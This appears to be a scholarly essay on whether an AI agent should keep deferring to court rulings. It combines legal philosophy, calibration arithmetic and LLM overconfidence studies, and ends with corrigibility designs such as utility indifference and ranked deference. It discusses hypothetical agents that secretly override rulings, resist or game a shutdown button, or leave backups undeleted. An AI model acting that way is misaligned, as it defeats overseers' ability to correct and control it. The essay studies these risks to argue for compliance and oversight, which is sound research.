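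Letting deference fade by domain has the advantage of depending on one general claim, that the agent now does better than the courts in that area. Developers could ask for evidence of this before letting the agent depart from any ruling, although reliable evidence would be hard to get. An agent that departs from rulings case by case makes a separate claim each time, and often nobody can check it before the agent acts.

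Someone other than the agent also has to fix the domains in advance. If the agent can draw the boundaries, it could define a domain as the questions about customer records on which it feels sure, and its deference would then fade case by case instead of by domain.

### Deferring up to a threshold

Perry thinks that excluding one's own judgment is only one of several sensible ways to act under uncertainty. In his example, someone hears that there is a 20% chance of rain. She ultimately cares whether it will rain, but because she doesn't know, she treats the chance as a reason to carry an umbrella, though a weaker one than certain rain would be. Perry regards an authority's directive as standing in for people's reasons in the same way that the chance stands in for the fact of rain. People need the directive because they don't know what their reasons require, and except in cases such as coordination,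 it doesn't change those reasons.

He describes two ways of deferring that don't shut out the subject's own view:

- A reweighting reason is a reason to treat some consideration as stronger or weaker than it seems to you. Excluding a consideration is the extreme case, in which you give it no weight.
- An epistemically bounded reason is a reason to follow someone else's judgment until your confidence that it is mistaken passes a set level. Perry calls this level the epistemic threshold.

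In the recordings case, an agent with a reweighting reason might count its textual arguments at half their apparent strength and keep the recordings only if those arguments still prevailed. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 would delete the recordings if it was 94% sure that the court was wrong, but keep them if it was 96% sure.

Raz considered partial deference and rejected it because he thought people do best by deferring completely to a better judge. Perry doesn't find this obvious but accepts it for the sake of argument in the case of reweighting. But he argues that the normal justification thesis can support a threshold well below certainty, for example when the authority is only moderately better than the subject and somewhat erratic. The override calculation supports him, because a subject who is right 99% of the time when she feels sure does better with such a threshold than without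 one.

Perry finds thresholds in many institutions. A university appeal committee may uphold a tenure decision it thinks is wrong, unless the error is manifest. When courts reviewed specialized tribunals, they once tried to separate errors about a tribunal's jurisdiction from errors about the merits, but had trouble drawing the line. A tribunal's powers usually take the form "if X exists, it may do Y", and whether X exists can be the most important question in the case. Courts in several countries began to ask instead whether the tribunal's decision was reasonable.

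On Perry's reading, a judge who calls a decision wrong but reasonable thinks that it is probably mistaken but that there is a real chance she is wrong. She could instead mean that the choice belonged to the tribunal, even if she is quite certain that she would have chosen better. *Loper Bright* preserved this second kind of deference for cases where a statute gives an agency discretion. The judge's growing confidence would undermine the deference Perry describes, but not the second kind.

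On the original payoffs, an AI agent that treats the ruling as evidence already defers unless its confidence exceeds 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1. Its designers could try to make that deference stable by raising the threshold to 0.99, or 99 to 1. This would help if the agent were overconfident. If it is right in only 80% of the disputes in which it claims 95% confidence, keeping the recordings in those disputes loses 0.2 on average, and the higher threshold prevents this loss. But a well-calibrated agent with the same threshold gives up 0.7 on average in each case in which it is 95% confident.

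No threshold short of certainty will hold indefinitely against an agent whose confidence keeps growing. If the odds the agent gave to being right in disputed cases doubled every year, raising the threshold from 5:1 to 99:1 would delay its first departure from deference by only a little over four years. Raising it again to 999:1 would add a little over three more.

The normal justification thesis can't easily support a stricter rule. Perry says that if someone is certain an authority has made a mistake, managing her own uncertainty ordinarily gives her no reason to follow the authority. She may have other reasons to comply, but they don't come from the authority being a better judge.

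### Thresholds for precedent

Perry justifies thresholds differently in the case of precedent. He imagines a judge with no statutes or precedents to follow, who decides each dispute as she thinks best. She sometimes changes her mind, so people can't predict her decisions and have trouble planning their lives.

A judge might try to decide as people expected her to, but they may have had no definite expectations, and litigants could lie about theirs afterwards. She might follow all her past decisions without exception, but then she would have to repeat decisions she was sure were wrong. Perry recommends that she defer to her past decisions up to a threshold, or give them extra weight, and adjust the threshold or weight with experience. A long line of cases might deserve more deference than one recent case. Predictability also matters more for contracts, which people plan, than for accidents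 caused by negligence.

The judge defers because other people need to plan, and this reason remains however good a judge she becomes. She has no particular reason to think that she judged better in the past. Perry argues that she also loses little accuracy by deferring, because when she only mildly disagrees with an earlier decision, her present opinion is not much more likely to be correct than that decision.

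If several earlier judges independently reached the same conclusion, they may be more reliable together than a later judge is alone. Perry cites a calculation about voters who are each right 51% of the time. If 100 of them vote independently and split 51 to 49, the majority is right about 52% of the time. If 1,000 of them split 510 to 490, the figure rises to 69%. Agreement among judges who have read one another's opinions would be weaker evidence.

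Perry thinks this fits the common law better than Raz's view that precedents create rules which exclude a judge's own assessment. Britain's highest court gave itself the power to overrule its past decisions in 1966. Afterwards, it asked whether a decision was "clearly wrong" or whether there was "a very good reason" to depart from it. The first test sounds like a threshold of confidence, and the second like a requirement to give the earlier decision extra weight.

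Perry would raise the thresholds at each step down a hierarchy of courts. He would also forbid lower courts to overrule higher ones, so that the state does not apply inconsistent principles to similar disputes. A trial judge could still refine a higher court's reasoning, but could not reject its decision even if she was 99.9% sure that it was wrong. This part of Perry's scheme is stable because no level of confidence would allow her to overrule the higher court.

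If the same pattern extended to the people who appear before the courts, the agent would have less freedom than the trial judge to reject the appeals court's reading. But the judge's duty to apply a precedent doesn't automatically bind a private party. Perry anticipates that Raz might instead allow the highest courts to revise the common law but bind citizens completely until those courts change it. Such a rule would keep the agent's deference stable, but it would need a justification that held even when the agent was more reliable than the court. Predictability could justify the rule if other people were relying on the ruling.

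### Pre-emption about belief

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's pre-emption thesis to belief. She argued that the fact that an authority believes something should replace your own reasons for and against believing it. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no basis for recognizing an outrageous claim. She would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony people weigh with the rest of their evidence. Christoph Jäger objects that a person with good reasons for a belief would have to stop relying on them once she learned that the authority shared it. He thinks a good authority should help people understand the subject.

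Pre-emption can discard information about how likely an answer is to be right, even when it leads to the right answer as often as weighing does. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that an agent is right 80% of the time and a court 90% of the time, that they start with even odds on a question, and that their mistakes are independent. If they agree, the odds in favor of their answer are 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If they disagree, the odds that the court is right are 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. An agent that weighs both judgments therefore accepts the court's answer in either case, as a pre-empting agent does, but the pre-empting agent is 90% confident whether or not its own reading agrees with the court's.

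This difference can change what the agent does with the recordings. Suppose the court says that keeping them is lawful, but the agent reads the statute as forbidding it. The pre-empting agent is 90% confident that the court is right, so it expects to gain 0.4 by keeping the recordings, and keeps them. The agent that weighs its own reading is only 69% confident, so it expects to lose about 0.85 by keeping them, and deletes them. Replacing its own judgment with the court's can therefore make an agent less cautious.

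This problem is specific to belief. Raz's theory is about action, so an agent could weigh all the evidence when forming its beliefs and still let rulings determine what it does. It could also limit pre-emption to rulings that forbid something, which would leave it free to be more careful than the law requires.

### Following a rule known to be imperfect

Rocchè reads Raz as offering an indirect theory of decision-making, on which people should aim at something other than their goal because that is the best way to reach it. He compares it with Derek Parfit's work on self-interest. In one of Parfit's examples, someone stranded in the desert could offer a passing driver a reward for taking her home. But she never does anything she believes would be worse for her, and she can't deceive people. Once home, she would have no selfish reason to pay, and the driver can tell that she wouldn't, so he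 leaves her in the desert. She would have been better off with a disposition to keep promises, even though it would sometimes lead her to act against her interests.

Parfit accepts that a theory might even imply that people should believe a different theory if doing so would make their lives go better. Rocchè thinks that following legal authority is an indirect strategy of another kind, because people who follow it use an unnatural method of deciding while knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong answer. He illustrates this with a restaurant that bans dogs to protect its customers from annoyance. The ban keeps out well-behaved dogs and lets in a pet bear. Someone who could apply the purpose of the ban perfectly would never do worse than someone who followed the ban, so people have reason to follow it only if they are likely to misapply its purpose.

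Rocchè suggests that this makes the rule of law psychologically demanding. Following a rule simplifies a decision, but it may not feel simpler to people who notice when the rule goes wrong but overlook how risky their ordinary reasoning is. He presents this as a hypothesis and offers no experiments to support it.

The same knowledge could make an AI agent's commitment unstable without any psychological strain. The agent adopts the rule because it believes its feeling of certainty is unreliable. If it later gets good evidence that it is right 99% of the time when it feels sure, following the rule without exception is no longer its best strategy. If it wrongly comes to believe this, it will drop the rule even though its feeling of certainty is still unreliable.

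Rocchè also finds Raz unclear about how people should exclude reasons. They might do so deliberately each time they decide, or they might treat exclusion as a goal to reach by any method that works, including forming habits that keep the excluded reasons from moving them. A habit could outlast the agent's belief that the rule was a good one. But if people may choose their methods of deciding by the results, Rocchè asks, why shouldn't they choose whichever methods best satisfy the original reasons, whether or not those methods exclude any reasons? An agent that could revise its own habits might ask the same question and drop the habit of deferring.

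Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons contribute nothing to deliberation that the ordinary balance of reasons could not. Much as Hurd did, he argues that the balance of reasons can explain equally well why the tired woman in Raz's example refuses a business proposal. He also argues that if broadly rational people rarely use exclusionary reasons to settle conflicts, sound practical reasoning probably doesn't require them.

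That last inference is weak. People may fail to use a good method because it is difficult, as Rocchè's hypothesis would predict. Himma's main claim is more persuasive for an agent that knows its own faults. If the agent knows it is right only 85% of the time when it feels sure, it can include that figure in its calculation and follow the court without excluding anything. Exclusion makes a difference when the agent doesn't know or believe this, but such an agent will also see no need for exclusion.

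Designers might try to avoid the problem by giving the agent a false belief that courts are never wrong, an extreme version of the strategy Parfit describes. Neth's objection to programming Rob to treat Alice as infallible also applies here. An agent with that belief would misunderstand appeals, dissents and overruled cases, and be a poor legal adviser to the company.

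## Is fading deference to courts acceptable?

If an agent has become a better judge of a statute than the courts are, it isn't obvious why anyone should want it to keep deferring. In the recordings case, obeying a mistaken ruling only loses the company some profit, because the agent deletes files it could have kept, but obeying other mistaken rulings does more damage.

### What constant compliance loses

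Suppose an agent decides disability claims, and an appeals court has read the statute to exclude a group of claimants. Refusing someone who is entitled to the money does 5 units of harm, and paying someone who isn't does 1. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the claimants being entitled, refusing does an expected harm of $5p$ and paying does an expected harm of $1-p$, so paying does less expected harm whenever $p$ exceeds 1/6.

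An agent that starts with even odds and reads statutes correctly 80% of the time would still put $p$ at about 31% after a contrary ruling from a court that is right 90% of the time. It should therefore pay, even though the court is the better judge and is probably right about these claimants. When compliance is the dangerous option, an agent that defers to the court only because its rulings are evidence will stop deferring long before its own judgment surpasses the court's.

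People also admire some who refused to comply. In the 1850s, Americans who sheltered people escaping from slavery defied a federal statute that the Supreme Court upheld in 1859. Some argued that the statute was unconstitutional, but many would have defied it anyway because they thought slavery was monstrous. On Hurd's account, the moral question is the one that matters. An agent that could never act against a ruling would have had to help send escaped people back to slavery.

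An agent that always complies also wastes what it knows. Suppose it faces 1,000 questions like the one about the recordings, keeping the recordings is lawful in 500 of them, and the court is right 90% of the time. The court would wrongly forbid keeping the recordings in 50 cases, and the agent would give up a gain of 1 in each, however well it understood the statute.

Some researchers accept fading deference for AI. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, although they were writing about a person's orders concerning her own preferences. Another defense is that an AI that reasons well would never stop listening altogether. If people objected to its plan so strongly that it would have put the chance of such an objection at one in a billion, it should suspect that it was missing something about what they want. Likewise, an agent that saw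 one court after another reject its reading of a statute should begin to doubt that reading. But this works only if the agent can think of the possibility it missed, which Carey's faulty AI could not.

### The agent certifies itself

An agent that overrides a court has decided that its own judgment is better, and some evidence suggests that language models favor their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on three benchmarks, with three measures of confidence. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was their own than when a user had supplied the same one.

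A much smaller bias could change what happens to the recordings. An agent should follow the ruling if its readings are right 97% of the time, but not if they are right 99% of the time.

One reply is that anyone who follows another person's judgment as evidence, including Hurd's citizen, has to decide when to stop. A patient who concludes that her doctor is wrong has also certified her own judgment. So self-assessment can't be illegitimate in every case, and it may be possible to improve an AI's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting a model's answer as if a user had given it improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

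An outside body, such as a regulator, could also certify agents. It might test an agent on privacy statutes and allow it to depart from court rulings in that area only if it passed. The agent's deference would still fade, but based on an outside assessment. It would be hard to find a test that works.

### Mistakes gather in the overrides

An agent overrides a court only when the two disagree, which is also where most of its mistakes turn up if they are independent of the court's. Suppose the agent claims to be right 99% of the time, and keeps the recordings whenever it reads the statute as permitting this and the court has ruled the other way. The results over the same 1,000 questions depend on how accurate it really is:

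| True accuracy of the agent | Number of overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Average gain per override | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 54 | 92% | +0.5 | +27 |
| 97% | 62 | 78% | −0.3 | −19 |
| 95% | 70 | 68% | −0.9 | −65 |
| 90% | 90 | 50% | −2.0 | −180 |

If an agent's overall accuracy is nine percentage points lower than it claims, its overrides are about 42 points less accurate than that claim implies. It also overrides the court two-thirds more often than it would if the claim were true, so its total loss is several times the gain it expected.

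Real agents may do worse than the table suggests, because it assumes that the agent is equally overconfident on every question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore 2026; not the legal philosopher) found that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, and underconfident on easy ones. The questions that reach an appeals court tend to be difficult, since people seldom pay to litigate a statute whose meaning is plain. An agent could therefore have an excellent record on routine compliance and still be badly overconfident in the cases where it would override a court.

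None of this counts against a well-calibrated agent, whose calculation already allows for the court's disagreement. Human dissenters have the same problem, since they too disobey only when they disagree. An auditor could look for warning signs without knowing the right answers, by counting how often the agent disagrees with the court. An agent that is right 99% of the time should disagree with this court on about 108 of the 1,000 questions, counting both kinds of ruling, while one that is right 90% of the time would disagree on 180.

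However, the count doesn't show who is at fault. Like Rob with Alice's seat requests, an agent sure of its own 99% would blame the court for the extra disagreements, while an auditor who trusted the courts would blame the agent.

### Copies of one mistake

Suppose the appeals court was right about the recordings, and 1,000 companies must decide what to do. If each has a human adviser who misreads the statute 1% of the time, and the advisers err independently, about ten companies will break the law. If all the companies use copies of one agent with the same error rate, there is a 99% chance that none will break the law and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of violations is ten in both cases.

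Correlation therefore does no harm on average unless many violations at once are worse than the same number spread out, as they often would be. A customer who objects to one company's recordings can go to a competitor, but not if every competitor keeps them too. An agent that is right 99% of the time is right in 11 of every 12 overrides of this court, which makes keeping the recordings worthwhile when the possible loss is 5. If each company's loss rose above 11 when they all broke the law together, the copies should all comply.

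Separate advisers can also alert one another to mistakes. An adviser who found that 990 of her colleagues read the statute differently would have good reason to check her work, whereas a mistaken copy would find that the other 999 agreed with it. Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become increasingly "centralized and brittle" as AI agents take on more legal roles.

Different models can also share mistakes. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave ten models passages in which a US court cites an earlier case. The models had to choose from a list the holding (the point the earlier case decided) that the court was citing. In Demir's illustrative example, the right holding was missing from the list, and all six general-purpose models, from five companies, picked the same wrong one. One example can't show how often this happens. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments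 about the ordinary meaning of legal terms varied with model family, model size and even the wording of the question. Different models will therefore not always make the same mistake, but an agent whose reading depends on the question's wording has little justification for 99% confidence.

One advantage of copies over human advisers is that a developer who finds a mistake can correct it in all of them at once. Companies can also use a second model as a check. In one of Demir's experiments, accepting a model's answer only when a much cheaper model agreed cut the share of questions answered with a wrong holding from 18.4% to 9.4%. But it also made more work for people, because the share of questions sent to a human even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3% to 12.7%.

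### Whether anyone else can check

Perhaps outsiders could measure how far to trust the agent on each question instead of relying on its own assessment. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tried this with six open-weight reasoning models in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). They collected 347,496 worked answers and trained separate programs to predict whether each answer was right. Some programs used the model's internal states, and others used the text of its reasoning.

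When given one right answer and one wrong one, the program that was best at telling them apart ranked the right one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A different program had the best calibration, with an average gap of about 15 percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy. These are averages over six sets of test questions, only one of them legal, and the models were fairly small, so a stronger agent might be easier or harder to check. But the decision about the recordings depends on the difference between 97% and 99%, which a tool with a 15-point error can't detect.

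Nobody can measure a judge's confidence either, but the legal system does not rely on it. Judges hear both sides and give reasons, and higher courts can reverse them. The agent could also publish its reasons, which would help anyone able to evaluate them. If few people could, the rest would again have to rely on the agent's reputation.

Tests of calibration on legal questions have not been encouraging so far. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios based on real contract cases, with identifying names removed. In early 2026 they asked three consumer AI systems to answer each one as a senior Indian judge, give a definitive verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

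| System | Right answers out of 60 | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or higher every time it was wrong, so checking only its less confident answers would have caught none of its mistakes. All three systems did worst on ten scenarios about a contract remedy that the Indian parliament had changed in 2018, getting seven, six and five right. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the newer law, but could not confirm this. They also caution that demanding a definitive verdict may have inflated the confidence ratings, and that their results are not a formal estimate of calibration.

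Demir's study was much larger and tested whether models can detect that the right answer is missing. In 1,670 of its 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the right one, and the correct response was "none of these". The general-purpose models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. The most cautious model, one designed to return a probability for each option, did so in 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar weakness on questions about statutes. When models received only part of the material they needed, one correctly answered that material was missing 54% of the time and another 43%.

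Developers can improve calibration, at least on a narrow task. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 examples with correct answers, which reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 50 percentage points to about 2. The trained model still answered only 75% of the questions correctly. A well-calibrated agent with that accuracy would hardly ever have reason to override a court.

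### When the answer key may be wrong

That result shows calibration only against what courts wrote, because Demir counted an answer as right if it matched the holding in the court's opinion. This is the proper standard for checking citations, but no test scored against past decisions can show that an agent is a better judge than the courts.

Suppose developers scored the agent against past rulings, 90% of which were correct. If its mistakes were independent of the courts', an agent that was right 99% of the time would score 89.2%, and one that was right 97% of the time would score 87.6%. Over 1,000 questions, chance would typically move either score by about a point. An agent that had learned to predict rulings, mistakes included, would score 100%. Training an agent to be calibrated against these rulings would therefore teach it how confident to be about how courts will rule.

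Expert graders are an alternative, but they disagree with one another. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys graded 45 AI-written answers to legal research questions on 341 separate points. They agreed with their own majority on 83.4% of them. Even if the majority was always right, a single attorney would be too unreliable to certify an agent that claimed 99% accuracy.

One scenario from John and colleagues shows how this can affect a score. It concerned whether the 2018 change applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in late 2024 and left the question open. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence at 10. Its mistake was being certain, and a test that accepts only "yes" or "no" would miss that mistake about half the time.

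Some disputed questions may have no right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that using ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping", as the American judge Kevin Newsom did, assumes there is one correct answer to find. If the recordings statute is indeterminate, the agent can't be 99% likely to have read it correctly, and it doesn't know better than the court. The court's ruling would then matter mainly because somebody had to settle the question.

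Another approach is to compare a model's confidence with how judges divide. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) did this with votes from the European Court of Human Rights and found limited alignment. If the two matched well, an agent could use the model's confidence to tell which questions were contested and decide when to be careful, but not to tell which judges were right.

### Alexander's gap

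A developer therefore has to decide how the agent should treat rulings without knowing which of its overrides would be sound. Larry Alexander's argument for demanding compliance with the law was about people, but it fits this situation closely. In the passage Hurd quotes, he reasons that people may want the law enforced even when the balance of reasons is against complying, and may want officials to claim that everyone must comply. As she reads him, this gives people a reason to have the law punish even their justified disobedience.

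In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) explains how this could make sense. Sometimes it is right to break a rule, even though the rule would be worse if it contained an exception for such cases. People would claim the exception when it didn't apply, and their mistakes could outweigh the good it did. So there is a gap between what a person has reason to do and what people have reason to make their rules require.

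Alexander argues that those who make rules may have more expertise, or may work in better conditions, than someone who has to decide a particular case. This is a reply to the objection that if people are too fallible to apply an exception, they are also too fallible to write the rule.

He also considers a compromise, proposed by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in which people follow a rule unless the reasons against it are especially strong. This doesn't close the gap, because the reasons for breaking the rule will sometimes be stronger than the reasons for following it, but not by the required margin. Without that margin, people would follow the rule only when they had no better reason to break it, and it would hardly be a rule. A demanding confidence threshold for the agent is the same kind of compromise, because an agent whose confidence falls just short of it still expects to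 do better by breaking the rule.

The developer's choice can be put in numbers. Suppose the agent claims to be right 99% of the time, and the developer thinks this is true with probability $r$ and that otherwise the agent is right only 90% of the time. From the earlier table, allowing overrides is worth

$$27r - 180(1-r)$$

over 1,000 questions, compared with 0 for requiring compliance. Allowing them is better only if $r$ exceeds about 0.87. A developer who is 80% sure of the agent should therefore forbid every override, even though an agent that really is right 99% of the time does better by overriding. The agent's own assurance doesn't help the developer choose, since it would claim 99% in either case.

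Hurd sets this argument aside as one about guidance rather than authority, but someone designing an agent is concerned only with guidance. Even if her theory of authority is correct, a developer could have good reason not to build an agent that acts on it.

But the argument doesn't always favor compliance, because it depends on whose mistakes do more harm. In the disability case the harms are reversed. Paying the claimants against the ruling prevents a harm of 5 when the agent is right and causes a harm of 1 when it is wrong, so a policy of paying would do good on average even if the agent were right in only half of its disputes with the court. Anyone who thinks a government agent should follow the ruling in this case too needs another reason, perhaps that courts rather than government offices have the job of settling what the statute means.

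Alexander regards the gap as unstable. People find it hard to punish someone they believe did the right thing, and a rational person who understands the rule will still sometimes break it. He mentions a few ways around this, including myths about the law's authority and more automatic punishment. Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and “the Gap”*, give reasons to think the gap might yet be closed. A developer, unlike a lawmaker, can shape how the agent itself makes decisions, but an agent that works out its reasons case by case will find the same exceptions that people do.

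### Complying and contesting

An agent that thinks a ruling is mistaken can obey it and still argue against it. It could delete the recordings, tell the company why it thinks the court was wrong, and help the company's lawyers ask a court to reconsider.

Suppose the company faces the same decision about five successive batches of recordings, each with the original payoffs. A legal challenge takes as long as one batch and costs 0.5 in legal fees. It succeeds 60% of the time if the agent is right about the statute and 5% of the time if the agent is wrong. If the challenge succeeds, the company keeps the other four batches; otherwise it deletes them too.

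| Share of disputes in which the agent is right | Overrides the ruling | Complies and contests | Complies silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | +2.5 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 78% | −1.5 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | +0.2 | 0 |

Overriding is better than contesting only if the agent is right in more than about 88% of its disputes with the court. Contesting comes out slightly ahead even when the agent is right only half the time. It therefore suits a developer who can't verify the agent's accuracy, because it is never much worse than the best alternative in the table. The exact figures depend on the assumed success rates, but the general pattern doesn't, because a mistaken challenge usually fails and loses only the fees, while a mistaken override breaks the law.

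A successful challenge also corrects the ruling for everyone it affects, whereas a quiet override helps only one company. Bringing a challenge puts the agent's argument before people who can reject it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legal systems use appellate review and precedent to limit disputes over interpretation, while the processes for training AI on written principles have no comparable safeguards. An agent's private reading of a statute gets that kind of scrutiny only if somebody takes it to court.

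Even people who break the law on principle usually do so openly. *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law* describes civil disobedience as lawbreaking that respects the legal system as a whole and aims at legal reform rather than impunity. An agent that secretly kept the recordings would be seeking impunity, whatever it thought of the statute.

Contesting is difficult in practice. The appeals court's reading binds the trial judge, so the company would expect to lose at first and would have to persuade the appeals court or the Supreme Court to change the law. Deleted recordings can't be recovered, so the company loses the first batch even if it wins. Kolt expects AI agents to go to court themselves, for example by suing to enforce a contract, but acknowledges significant legal obstacles. For now, the company would have to bring the case, and it might not think the recordings were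 worth the trouble.

Agents could also swamp the courts, since they can draft challenges with little effort. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented or misused by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A company that let its agent contest every ruling the agent doubted would add to that burden, so the company would need lawyers to choose which challenges were worth bringing.

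Contesting a ruling is least adequate when complying with it does grave and immediate harm. A successful appeal a year later would not have helped someone who had already been sent back to slavery. In such a case, the agent could openly refuse to carry out the act. For instance, it could pass the disability claims to a human official instead of rejecting them. That is a smaller step than paying the claimants on its own authority, because the official can still follow the ruling if the agent is wrong.

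## Designs in which deference does not depend on evidence

An agent that obeys a ruling while contesting it needs a motive to obey that persists even when it is certain the ruling is wrong. Evidence about the court can't provide that motive, so a designer has to build it into the agent's goals. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts with a cruder precaution, a person with a finger on a detonator who is ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then imagines an AI that is indifferent to the detonation and so has nothing to gain by interfering.

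### Making the agent indifferent to the switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) put this idea into a small formal model in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. In the model, the agent takes a first action $a_1$, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The programmers supply one utility function, $U_N$, for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down.

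The obvious combination, which uses $U_S$ if someone presses the button and $U_N$ if nobody does, gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2. An agent that expected someone to press the button would give up almost 8 units of utility to prevent it. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would prefer to be shut down, and might do harm to make the programmers press the button.

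Utility indifference adds a correction to $U_S$:

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. In the example, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, which makes shutting down worth 10 as well. The agent will no longer give up anything to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction depends only on its first action and can't affect which second action is best.

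Whether the agent shuts down doesn't depend on its opinion of the programmers, so it would do so even if it were certain they were making a mistake. Soares and colleagues doubted that an AI would be correctable just because it was uncertain about its goal, for much the same reason as in the problem of fully updated deference. They imagine an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

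In the recordings case, the court's ruling could serve as the button. $U_N$ would cover the agent's ordinary work for the company, and $U_S$ would reward complying with the ruling. After the ruling, the agent would delete the recordings whether its confidence that the court was wrong was 0.83 or 0.999. Before the ruling, it would not use any resources to make an unfavorable ruling less likely.

### Why nothing keeps the switch working

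An agent that gives up nothing to disable its switch will also give up nothing to maintain it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing software to control construction machinery. Suppose machines that obey a shutdown command are slightly harder to program, and machines that ignore one would do great damage after a shutdown.

| | Normal operation | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Shutdown after correction |
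|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that obey | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines that ignore the command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the command, even if it is sure that someone will press the button. The correction offsets all the damage, so only the saving of 0.1 affects the choice. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage. They consider the problem fairly central to the technique, because an agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until someone presses the button can't also make sacrifices to improve what happens afterwards.

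The agent with the recordings might have to choose a backup service. It would choose a slightly cheaper one even if that service couldn't erase individual files. When the court ordered the recordings deleted, the agent would delete its own copies but leave the backups in place.

The correction can also reward an agent for getting itself shut down at convenient times. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But suppose the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and because the correction is based on that case, the agent values building the arm at 10. In the same way, the agent with the recordings could gain by arranging in advance to provoke a lawsuit if the recordings turned out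 to be inaudible.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for such a design. The AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent anyone from using it, and should not want to cause its use. The 2015 version does not achieve the first aim and only partly achieves the other two because of the coin problem. Soares and colleagues report that a version by Armstrong avoided the machinery problem but still led agents to take bad gambles.

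Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key elements. Holtman warns that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

### Ranking deference above the task

A designer could instead make deference the agent's most important goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five goals in a fixed order:

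1. Deference: the AI scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points for any change in how likely it thinks the off switch is to work.
3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it loses points for actions that change how well a range of other goals could be achieved, which is a way of discouraging irreversible side effects.
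5. Task: it gets the ordinary value of its work, which must lie between $-B$ and $B$.

In a lexical ordering, a lower goal matters only when the higher ones are tied, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Nayebi approximates this by multiplying the goals by weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$ and adding them up. The weights must be far enough apart, and one of the conditions is

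$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

The payoffs for the recordings run from −5 to +1, so $B$ can be 5. Weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 then satisfy the condition. If the agent acts without asking, it loses 46 points for deference and can gain at most 45 from truthfulness, caution and the task combined. So it will ask before keeping the recordings even if it is 99.9% sure that they are lawful. This works only because the value of the task has a limit. Otherwise, high enough stakes would outweigh any fixed weight.

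Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, with messages added. In that round, the best policy for this AI is to wait whenever it can, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and otherwise do its task as well as possible. The result doesn't depend on who has which information or on how rational the human is.

The drawback is that the AI also waits when it shouldn't. A self-driving car built this way would wait for the toddler's approval. Always asking also loses value in the first file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues. Nayebi's AI could avoid that loss by telling the human which code it has. She would then make the right choice every time, for an average payoff of 2 instead of the 1.75 the pair could achieve without such messages. Communication can therefore greatly reduce the loss from unconditional deference,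 as long as the human can understand what the AI tells her.

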